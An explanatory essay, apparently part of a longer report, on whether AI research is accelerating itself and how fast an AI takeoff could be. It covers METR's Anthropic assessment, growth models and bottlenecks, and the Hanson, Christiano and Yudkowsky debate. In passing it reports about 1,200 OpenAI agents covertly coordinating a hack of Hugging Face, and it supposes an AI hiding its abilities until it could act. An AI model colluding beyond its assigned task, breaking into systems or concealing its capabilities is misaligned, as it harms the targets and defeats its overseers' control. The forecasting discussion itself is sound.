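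In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

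A few weeks later, in an interview published on 29 November and covered by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements can be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI might contribute a great deal and still only keep progress at its usual pace. But people tend to speak more loosely in interviews, and "self-improvement" can describe anything from AI that writes code to AI that runs the whole research program.

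### Can researchers tell how much AI helps them?

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial of how AI affects programming speed. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

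That result is a poor guide to the AI of late 2026. In a follow-up METR reported in February 2026, AI seemed to save returning participants about 18% of their time and new recruits about 4%, but both estimates were compatible with no saving. METR thought the estimates were too low, because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which would have removed some of the tasks where it helped most. Kwa notes that people's reluctance to give up AI has made such trials impractical, and that engineers and researchers in a METR survey reported an uplift of about 2x.

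The gap between how fast people felt they were working and how fast they actually worked is the part of the 2025 results that remains useful. In March 2026 the median respondent to Anthropic's staff survey claimed to produce four times as much with AI. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks what the exact question was and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) had similar complaints about an earlier survey, which Anthropic used as evidence that its models posed little risk. METR said that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

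### A doubling at Anthropic

METR's estimate for Anthropic doesn't depend mainly on what staff believe. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR's researchers analyzed internal data and interviewed employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic's models had gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. The researchers were confident that growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and their best guess was that AI had.

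Growth in computing power can easily be mistaken for self-improvement. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, but it also had far more computing power. By Greenblatt's formula, a company that triples its computing power increases its research input by a factor of 1.6 even if AI does none of the work. Conversely, if a company's supply of chips grows more slowly than before, help from AI might only make up the difference and go unnoticed because progress would look ordinary.

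Outsiders can't check how METR excluded computing power, because Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's estimate also spans a wide range, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

The public part of the case is a graph of Anthropic's models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and the estimated speedup depends on where one thinks the trend changed. In April, Anthropic calculated that progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it came with the next version, Opus 4.6. dprkay (2026) shows in *dprkay's Shortform* that the later data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate.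 Unlike a steeper trend, which could last, a jump from a larger model would be a one-off gain.

The gains in capabilities may also be concentrated in certain kinds of tasks. METR's conclusion applies to tasks specified well enough for a program or another model to grade. In an earlier analysis of public models, Epoch AI also found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on problems with checkable answers.

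Anthropic's statements have moved toward METR's number. In April it wrote that AI was "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress. In August it wrote "not yet by a factor of 2" in its public report and put the central estimate just below two in the private version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that private version. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling that AI plausibly caused. Anthropic has an obvious reason to look fast because it is about to sell shares, but it has also promised to be careful, which gives it a reason to stay just under its threshold.

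### How much help would a doubling take?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's estimate. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes like this:

1. AI improves through better methods and through more training computation. If only the methods speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
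2. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter about equally and the computing power for experiments grows as before, labor has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labor needed to keep up the new pace goes on rising. After several months it might be about ten times the old amount.

Kwa had estimated that a doubling would need an uplift of only about 3.5. Cotra's number is higher mainly because she counts training computation as a separate source of progress that hasn't sped up, and because she allows for ideas getting harder to find.

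Her version implies that the uplift had reached ten by October, which seems a large rise from the two or three suggested by the spring's code figures. Cotra observes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, which is consistent with her version, but the 2025 trial gives good reason to distrust such reports. Either AI now helps with much more than code, or the true speed-up is nearer the bottom of METR's range, or research depends less on labor and experiments than these formulas assume. The redacted evidence might settle which explanation is right.

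### Several companies at once

AI has entered research as a set of tools that are good at some jobs and poor at others. People adopt them one job at a time, starting with coding and monitoring training runs, and still choose the goals. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell coding agents to anyone who will pay. This is close to what Hanson expected in 2008. He argued that people have always used better tools to make better tools, which speeds up work in many places without letting any one owner capture most of the gains.

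The competition between AI companies also supports Hanson. If two companies start level and one doubles its pace for a year while the other doesn't speed up, the faster one ends up ahead by what used to be a year of progress. Anthropic has no such lead in public rankings, where it has been trading first place with OpenAI and Google. Its rivals may have sped up as well, or made up the difference with computing power, as Google's account suggests. Anthropic may also be further ahead with models it hasn't released.

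Yudkowsky could reply with his own analogy of a nuclear pile. Suppose people at a company find one improvement a month, and each improvement to the AI leads to *k* further improvements on average. The total settles at 1/(1 − *k*) improvements a month. A doubled pace corresponds to a *k* of 0.5, far below the threshold of 1 at which he expected a foom. At 0.9 the pace would be ten times the original, and at 1 it would keep rising without settling. On this view, a modest and steady speed-up is to be expected while *k* is well below 1, and it doesn't guarantee that the pace will stay modest as *k* rises. Whether *k* can keep rising depends on the bottlenecks that full automation would meet.

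The gradual start does count against his picture of the approach to that threshold. Thousands of agents at several large companies are improving the next model together with the people who direct them, whereas he imagined one program in a basement. If *k* approaches 1, it will probably do so at more than one company, and the outcome will depend on how far apart the companies are then. METR's researchers found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back. They also reported that AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although Anthropic's staff told them of "signs of life" there.

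## Would fully automated AI research outrun its bottlenecks?

Economists now approach this question with growth models, which Hanson urged Yudkowsky to use in 2008. Yudkowsky took an early step toward them in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", his 2013 paper in the ebook. He wanted each side to write down a curve showing how much further improvement it expected from investing in better minds, so that people could check the curves against history. His own argument stayed mostly verbal, but others have since supplied the equations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites both men's work from 2008.

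Most of these models describe a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research and progress keeps accelerating even though the stock of chips stays fixed or grows slowly. Economists assume few or no new chips because a chip factory takes years to build, while a better AI can start work on its successor almost at once.

### The growth model

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research in general:

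*growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)*

*A* is the level of software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips. *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of *A* takes 2^β times as long as the last.

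Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. *R* therefore grows in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes (with a different constant)

*growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β)*

Growth speeds up if the ratio *r = λ/β* is above 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

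If λ = 1 and *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, and even infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine times the length of the first. If the first took 4.5 months, roughly the current rate for training efficiency, software would become infinitely efficient in about three and a half years. That is physically impossible, so *r* must fall below 1 at some point. If *r* is 0.8 from the start, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last, and the tenth takes nearly five times as long as the first.

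A high *r* isn't enough by itself to make progress accelerate. Between 1971 and 2014, the density of transistors on chips doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so *r* for chips was about 5. Progress stayed steady because denser chips didn't automate most of the engineers' work. Yudkowsky's point about closing the loop appears in this model as the assumption that *R* grows with *A*.

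By the time AI research is fully automated, there could already be enough chips to run a very large AI workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. Models have used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a researcher a working day, so those chips could do the work of some 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times larger or smaller, and the calculation assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models do.

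In their growth calculation, Chan and colleagues start at today's pace and ignore any sudden jump from this workforce. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is odd because researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. Other economists cap λ at 1. With λ at 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

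### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho did this for computer chess in 2024. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published two further estimates, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). Ho and Whitfill added more for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The newest estimate is in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which also collects the earlier ones.

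| Estimate | Based on | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

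Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend both above and below it. Tadepalli's calculation shows how little separates the two outcomes. The computing power needed to get a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year. Pooling that rate with three estimates of training efficiency gives about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the pooled rate by the logarithm of the staff growth rate gives 1.07.

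The answer depends heavily on the rate of progress. Anson Ho's range for training efficiency gains, from twofold to fiftyfold a year, would put *r* anywhere from 0.8 to 4.5, assuming the same growth in staff.

Chan and colleagues give reasons the estimates could be too high or too low. Past software gains came while computing power was growing fast, and some of them, like the transformer, helped mainly at large scale. If the supply of chips were fixed, *r* could therefore be lower than estimates from past gains. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. They also treat researchers as interchangeable, though a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could. If so, smarter AI would be worth more than the model implies.

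The measures of effort are also crude. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in a field, which misses contributions from neighboring fields. They think the whole debate rests on weaker data than most people realize, and they would rather run experiments than refine the historical estimates. That seems right, since none of these figures comes from a period when AI did most of the research, and the model's users want to apply it to growth far faster than the growth economists have tested it on.

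### Tasks that people still do

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research. By Amdahl's law, any remaining human work limits the pace, but Tadepalli shows that this needn't prevent an explosion if the human share keeps shrinking. Halving the share of work that only people can do at least doubles the maximum pace of research.

An explosion then requires AI to improve fast enough in two ways. It must learn to do more of the tasks, or the work left to people will slow everything down. It must also need less computing power to run, because developers have to spread a fixed number of chips over more and more tasks. Using METR's time horizons, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. On the central figures, AI's range of tasks grows more than three times as fast as an explosion requires, while efficiency only just grows fast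 enough. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion.

The 60% figure is probably too generous. It comes from the lengths of 96 METR tasks, and it assumes that AI can do every research task below a certain length. But the parts of research that AI does worst, such as deciding what is worth studying, are hard for reasons other than their length.

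According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, AI progress at present, with people still involved in the research, would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on this index. Anthropic's models had risen 16 points since AI was of little measurable help, so even the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported works out at only 9% a point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). A gain of 15% a point would have multiplied productivity about ninefold.

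That calculation dates from September 2026. Cotra later put the increase in Anthropic's research labor at a factor of about ten, which is much closer to the threshold, though it counts only labor. Newer models have also scored higher on the index.

Even a real acceleration could be what the same paper calls a "growth spurt". Amdahl's law applies to the computing power used in training as well as to researchers' time. If two processes each use half the computing power and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most halve the total. Progress would then look explosive for a while before stalling.

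### Computing power for experiments

Automated researchers would also need chips to test their ideas. Whether a fixed supply stops them depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company will use σ% more computing power per researcher. Either input can largely replace the other if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, research needs both, and adding researchers without chips eventually achieves almost nothing.

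If the two inputs matter equally today, the greatest possible speed-up from unlimited researchers on a fixed supply of chips is

*2^(σ/(1−σ))*

That limit is 2 times at a σ of 0.5, 32 times at 0.83 and 512 times at 0.9, and there is no limit when σ is 1 or more. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, works through the 0.83 case, in which an unlimited supply of godlike AIs would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. This would be a weak limit on a takeoff, since a year's worth of progress would take about 12 days.

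In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies used much more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which is high enough for an intelligence explosion.

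They then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those experiments had become more expensive because models grew faster than computing power got cheaper. The estimate in this version was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

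Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training, every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. The assumption also fixes the number of full-size experiments, so the second version was unlikely to show companies replacing experiments with thought. The first version's estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently.

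Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power that experiments need. If each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers, chips are much less of a bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same algorithms also improve the largest training runs, so a company that always needs to test ideas near full size can run no more tests than before.

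The disagreement therefore depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If tests at a thousandth of full size are good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many, but that is a one-time gain. To escape the bottleneck for good, researchers would have to keep learning more from ever smaller tests. Scaling laws show that small experiments can sometimes predict large ones, but researchers relying on small tests would have badly underrated the transformer.

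### Training time

A large training run can take three months or more. If a company has to finish such a run before it can use its latest ideas, it gets at most four generations of AI a year, however fast its researchers think. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) studies how such delays between generations affect an intelligence explosion.

Companies can partly avoid the wait by improving a model after its main training, as they already do with reinforcement learning. They can also use better algorithms to shorten the training run. But a doubling in efficiency lets them train the same model in half the time or a better model in the same time, and they can't get the full benefit of both.

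The growth model gives a rough estimate of how much retraining slows progress. Suppose λ = 1, *r* = 1.2, and training time is already the limit, so it has to shrink as fast as the doubling time does. The company must then use about a twelfth of each doubling to shorten training runs. Each doubling takes about 6% less time than the last, instead of 11% less, and all the doublings together take about 18 times as long as the first, instead of nine times. On these assumptions, retraining slows an explosion considerably but doesn't prevent one, because the threshold is still an *r* of 1.

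### Data and the world outside the laboratory

Scarce data is the most serious bottleneck for Yudkowsky's scenario, because an AI could be good at AI research and still lack the data to become good at everything. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028. Practice on problems with checkable answers can make up for some of the shortage. AI research is well suited to such practice, since an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result.

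Other work gives slower and noisier feedback. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that automated research won't quickly produce an AI that is superhuman in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An AI that improved itself in an isolated data center would keep improving on its tests, and might seem close to superintelligence, without getting much better at work outside. It would need to practice in the real world to learn that work, so progress in most fields would depend on how fast people deployed AI there.

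*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the research loop to keep accelerating, so an explosion could stay largely confined to fields like programming and mathematics.

This is close to Hanson's view that most of a mind's power comes from knowing many particular things. Much of that knowledge is not written down, and an AI can't work out how a particular factory or hospital runs just by thinking in a data center. The best reply is that people learn new jobs from far less experience than today's AI needs. If automated researchers found a way for AI to learn as efficiently, it would still need practice, but much less. Nobody knows how hard that discovery would be. Reed's argument is strong against an explosion that comes only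 from making existing methods cheaper, but much weaker against one that comes from a better way to learn.

### How fast would it be?

Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They count only gains from software, and growth in computing power would add to those gains. They assume software efficiency can grow by a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion, or about 20 to 53 doublings, before it reaches its limits. The upper figure is not far from the sixty doublings Hanson thought a foom would need, although he was counting an AI's total capacity.

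In the simple model, the limit changes the size of the explosion much more than its length. If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first 20 doublings take about 37 months and the next 33 take only about four more, with the last taking eight hours. No training run or large experiment could finish that quickly, so the bottlenecks would probably limit the speed of progress long before the last doubling.

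In the AI Futures Project's forecast, AI first automates coding, then research taste (the judgment of which experiments are worth running), and then drives progress to superintelligence. Better taste offers a way around the experiment bottleneck because it gets more out of the same chips. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group now expected less speed-up before that point. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has already doubled, with people still directing the research, is a reason to move the date earlier again.

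Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, expects much slower progress. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. He thinks AI will become central to building AI, but that a larger share of the work will be wasted as the amount of work grows. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's prediction error, while top researchers balance many goals at once. Copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, and few people could think up 300 useful tasks a day for them. He says company leaders will also keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips.

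Lambert's point about similar agents implies a low λ in the growth model. If λ were 0.5, a hundred times as many agents would make progress only ten times as fast, though a large enough workforce could still bring a big speed-up. Lambert's limit on how many tasks people can assign matters only while people assign them. Agents may also organize themselves better than he expects. In an incident that Chan and colleagues describe, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately set up a message board and coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. This is weak evidence about research, because breaking into a company is a much more clearly defined job than inventing the next transformer.

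Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up since Lambert wrote, which doesn't fit the linear trend he forecast. But he also expected a huge step in 2026 from applying AI throughout the development process, followed by slower gains once the easy uses ran out. It will take another year or two to tell whether the speedup is that step or a continuing acceleration.

In a pilot survey that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median forecaster with a strong track record gave 8%. Both groups answered before most of the evidence of acceleration appeared.

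### One laboratory or the whole field?

A fast result in these models doesn't show that takeoff would be local, because their equations don't include rivals. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says that its model can describe either a whole economy or a single company, and the condition for acceleration is the same for both. If several companies automate their research within a few months of each other, the model applies to each of them.

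Faster growth would still make a lead of a given length matter more. On Chan and colleagues' path, a leader three months ahead of its rival is about 1.5 times as far along at first, and about 11 times as far along once the leader's progress is ten times as fast. The growth model leaves out anything that might shorten or lengthen the three-month lead.

The estimates of *r* also depend on several companies learning from each other. Ho and Whitfill compare progress in a whole field with the number of people who publish in it, and Tadepalli compares industry-wide gains in efficiency with the growth of leading companies' staff. A company that improved its software partly with other people's ideas would look more productive than it was, and *r* would be lower for a company that had to find every idea itself. A leader that stopped sharing its methods would make research harder for its rivals and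 could still use whatever they published. But once it was far ahead, their discoveries would help it little, and it would need an *r* above 1 from its own research alone.

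## Can takeoff be continuous and still fast?

Takeoff can be continuous and still fast, because a curve can climb steeply without jumping. Paul Christiano's position, which falls between Hanson's and Yudkowsky's, relies on this possibility. In "Takeoff speeds" (2018), he argued that before anyone has extremely powerful AI, somebody will have slightly less powerful AI that is already changing the economy. In "Arguments about fast takeoff", he argued that most of the disagreement is about the period before powerful AI exists.

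Christiano's reasoning is largely economic. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier about half that sum would probably have paid for a less capable AI that could still transform much of the economy. Whoever built it would have made enormous profits for those six months. Christiano expected somebody to have taken that opportunity, and the smaller ones before it.

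### How fast is "slow"?

Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some full four-year period before it first doubles within one year. The name is misleading because even the early part of a "slow" takeoff would be several times faster than current growth. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

| Output doubles every | Growth in a year |
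|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly now) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 1 year | 100% |
| 1 month (the slow end of Hanson's forecast) | about 4,100-fold |

No large economy has managed the third row. China's output grew by a little over 60% in its best four years since 1978.

The test measures how steeply growth accelerates, not whether it is smooth. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, the economy might double in eight years, then four, then two, then one, and the takeoff counts as slow. If each takes a fifth as long, a four-year doubling is followed by one of less than ten months, so the first one-year doubling starts before the four-year one has finished. The takeoff then counts as fast, even though growth is continuous throughout.

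AI Impacts, a research group, checked whether the economy had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. Hanson's fitted curves contain at least one such case. When farming took over, output on those curves doubled within 2,000 years without having doubled over the previous 8,000. The data for that period are thin, but a takeoff that failed Christiano's test might have a precedent.

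Hanson's own forecast would pass this test narrowly, if at all. He thought output might start doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. To pass, the economy would have to double before then, over one ordinary year and three accelerating ones. Christiano expected the world economy to accelerate more gently than Hanson did, though people often treat him as Hanson's successor.

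### When does AI overtake its researchers?

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a long and exasperated response to "Takeoff speeds". He and Christiano then argued for several days on Discord, where Ajeya Cotra joined them.

Christiano imagined measuring how long a given AI would take to foom with no human help. He guessed this time was falling by about half each year. Human researchers were improving AI too, so AI would take over from them only when it could make progress about as fast as they did. If people had been doubling AI's capability once a year, the next doublings might take six months, then three months, and so on. He saw no reason to expect AI to jump from far below human speed to doubling its capability in ten seconds.

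Growth on this smooth path would still become very fast. The first ten doublings after AI takes over would together last just under a year and multiply its capability by about a thousand, with the tenth taking less than nine hours. Christiano considered this version unlikely, partly because he expected people and AI together to keep outperforming AI alone for a while. But it shows that a takeoff can be continuous in Christiano's sense and still be nearly as fast as Yudkowsky expected.

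Yudkowsky doubted that the time to foom would fall along any such curve. He didn't think GPT-3 would foom even if it had a billion times as long. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected the time to drop at some point from infinity to a finite number, which Yudkowsky expected to be small and Christiano expected to be large. They agreed that an AI able to foom in two years would come before one able to foom in two hours, but Yudkowsky doubted whether it would come more than two years before.

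Christiano argued in "Takeoff speeds" that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean a month or an hour, and pointed again to the tiny difference between a nuclear pile that dies out and one that explodes. Scott Alexander objected in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that nothing in AI corresponds to the loss of neutrons. A system that keeps finding improvements also keeps their benefits, he argued, so it will get there eventually, and the only question is how long it takes. That is right as long as more improvements are within its reach, but the process can still stall if each one makes the next much harder to find.

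### Go, airplanes and neglected problems

They disagreed about whether AlphaGo had been a jump. Christiano calculated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points stronger than the top program of 2012, a gain that would have taken sixteen years at that rate but took about five. Christiano first estimated that the system was around five years ahead of schedule, but raised this to about ten after working through the numbers.

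Christiano attributed the jump in Go to earlier neglect. Individual programmers had written many of the earlier Go programs, and then DeepMind assigned a large team to the problem. Chess had attracted far more effort and improved much more steadily. Christiano expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by the time it could transform the world, so that no such easy gains would remain.

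Yudkowsky replied that large investments often miss what matters. The Wright brothers succeeded while others spent far more on better ways to travel, and the first nuclear pile was only a small part of military research. Likewise, a trillion dollars might go into AI while the decisive prototype comes from a neglected part of the field. Christiano answered that the Wrights' airplane had to get much better before it mattered, and that by then aviation was an industry.

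Hanson overestimated competition in a crowded industry at least once. He expected competitors to erode the large markup on Nvidia's chips because the company had built its lead when the market was small. Instead, Nvidia became the world's most valuable company in 2024. Heavy investment in an industry can benefit its leader for years before competitors catch up.

Another reason Yudkowsky distrusted smooth graphs is that they may not measure what people care about. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper the year it goes from 5 to 15, but everything changes the year it goes from 66 to 200, even though the rate of improvement is the same. An AI that intended harm might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act.

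World output could be an especially misleading measure of whether AI progress is continuous, because AI could improve smoothly and still fail Christiano's test if regulation kept people from using it. Yudkowsky thought regulation would keep useful AI out of housing, medicine and transport, so growth might stay near 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. Christiano pointed to factories, solar panels and computer chips, where he expected fewer obstacles. This disagreement about regulation is separate from their disagreement about AI itself.

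### What could they bet on?

Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on almost anything, but both expected existing trends to continue until shortly before the end. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put a 25% chance on the economy growing by more than 10% a year four years in a row before 2045. Yudkowsky thought this much less likely, but he could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world ended first.

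Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a forecast about AI and mathematics on which they disagreed. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed the result, according to the comments under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky's probability was at least twice as high, so someone who had trusted both men equally would now trust him at least twice as much. Christiano thought a smaller change would be reasonable, since neither had studied the question carefully.

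The result's implications for takeoff are less clear. Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, but he called it weak evidence about continuity in crowded fields because few people had worked on proving theorems by computer. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems both systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder, so the medal came early without showing a jump. Christiano's comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* fits this reading, since he put four years of public progress in mathematics near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

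### How often does technology jump?

In 2020, Katja Grace and her colleagues published a systematic search that tried to replace this exchange of favorite examples. They collected records for 38 trends, such as the longest bridge span and the power of explosives, and measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. If the longest bridge span had been growing by a meter a year and a new bridge added 100 meters, they counted that as a 100-year jump.

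They found ten events that clearly produced a jump of more than a century's progress in at least one trend. These included the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the George Washington Bridge, which nearly doubled the record span set two years before. About a third of the trends had at least one jump of that size, and about half had a jump of some kind.

The team had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so these shares are too high for technology in general. Even so, each trend averaged only about one large jump per thousand years, or roughly a 5% chance in any fifty years. Christiano seems right that large jumps are rare, but they are common enough that nobody should rule one out for AI, especially since a single system can be ahead in many abilities at once. It also matters which measure jumps, since the bridge's huge jump in span didn't transform the world.

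### A climb of about three years

Tom Davidson built a detailed model of continuous takeoff in 2023. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) compares its result to Mount Everest, which is continuous but still a bad place to ski. Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do 20% of people's work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of it, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

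Davidson's model counts effective computing power, which grows with better methods as well as more chips. His best guess was that the last stage needs about ten thousand times as much of it as the first. If computation grows fourfold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, effective computing power grows about elevenfold a year, and a ten-thousandfold increase takes just under four years. In the model, AI also speeds up research on chips and methods, which shortens that time.

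The weakest part of the calculation is the factor of ten thousand, because nobody knows how much more computation AI would need to do all of the work rather than a fifth of it. If the true factor were a hundred, the same growth rates would cover it in about two years. Davidson allowed for this uncertainty, giving about a 25% chance that going from a fifth of the work to all of it would take less than a year.

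Later models have addressed two parts of Davidson's question separately. GATE (2025), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and others, covers the wider economy, including how much people would choose to invest in AI. Davidson and the AI Futures Project have focused on automated AI research, where progress could be very fast while humans still did most other work.

### Three positions

| | Hanson | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
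|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | A few years from the first sign to a world economy that doubles monthly or faster | Years of visibly faster growth, then doublings within a year | Anywhere from hours to a couple of years |
| **Continuity** | A sudden change in the growth rate, with capabilities built up piece by piece | Each system only somewhat better than the last | A threshold beyond which improvement feeds on itself |
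| **Locality** | Many traders and rivals | A huge industry in which it is hard to get far ahead | One system beyond everyone's control |

Like Hanson, Christiano expected many competitors and expected powerful systems to have useful predecessors, but he dropped Hanson's view that brain emulation would come first. He also relied less on having decades to prepare, since in 2022 he gave a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040. He was much less confident than Hanson, who had put Yudkowsky's scenario below 1%. Christiano gave a fast takeoff, which he defined more broadly, about one chance in three.

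People preparing for a continuous takeoff can learn more along the way, because they see weaker systems first. They can test those systems, and governments can react. A continuous takeoff can still be dangerous. Raemon, a commenter whom Alexander quotes, finds it potentially more frightening than a sudden one, because the world may keep changing too quickly for anyone to carry out a plan.

### A curve that starts afresh

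Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, still expects a sharp break in AI progress. The first part of his "Foom & Doom" (2025) is named after Yudkowsky's "brain in a box in a basement." Byrnes thinks superintelligence will come from a future algorithm that learns more like the human brain, not from today's language models. Smooth progress in language models would then not show how fast the new algorithm would improve, because the two would develop separately.

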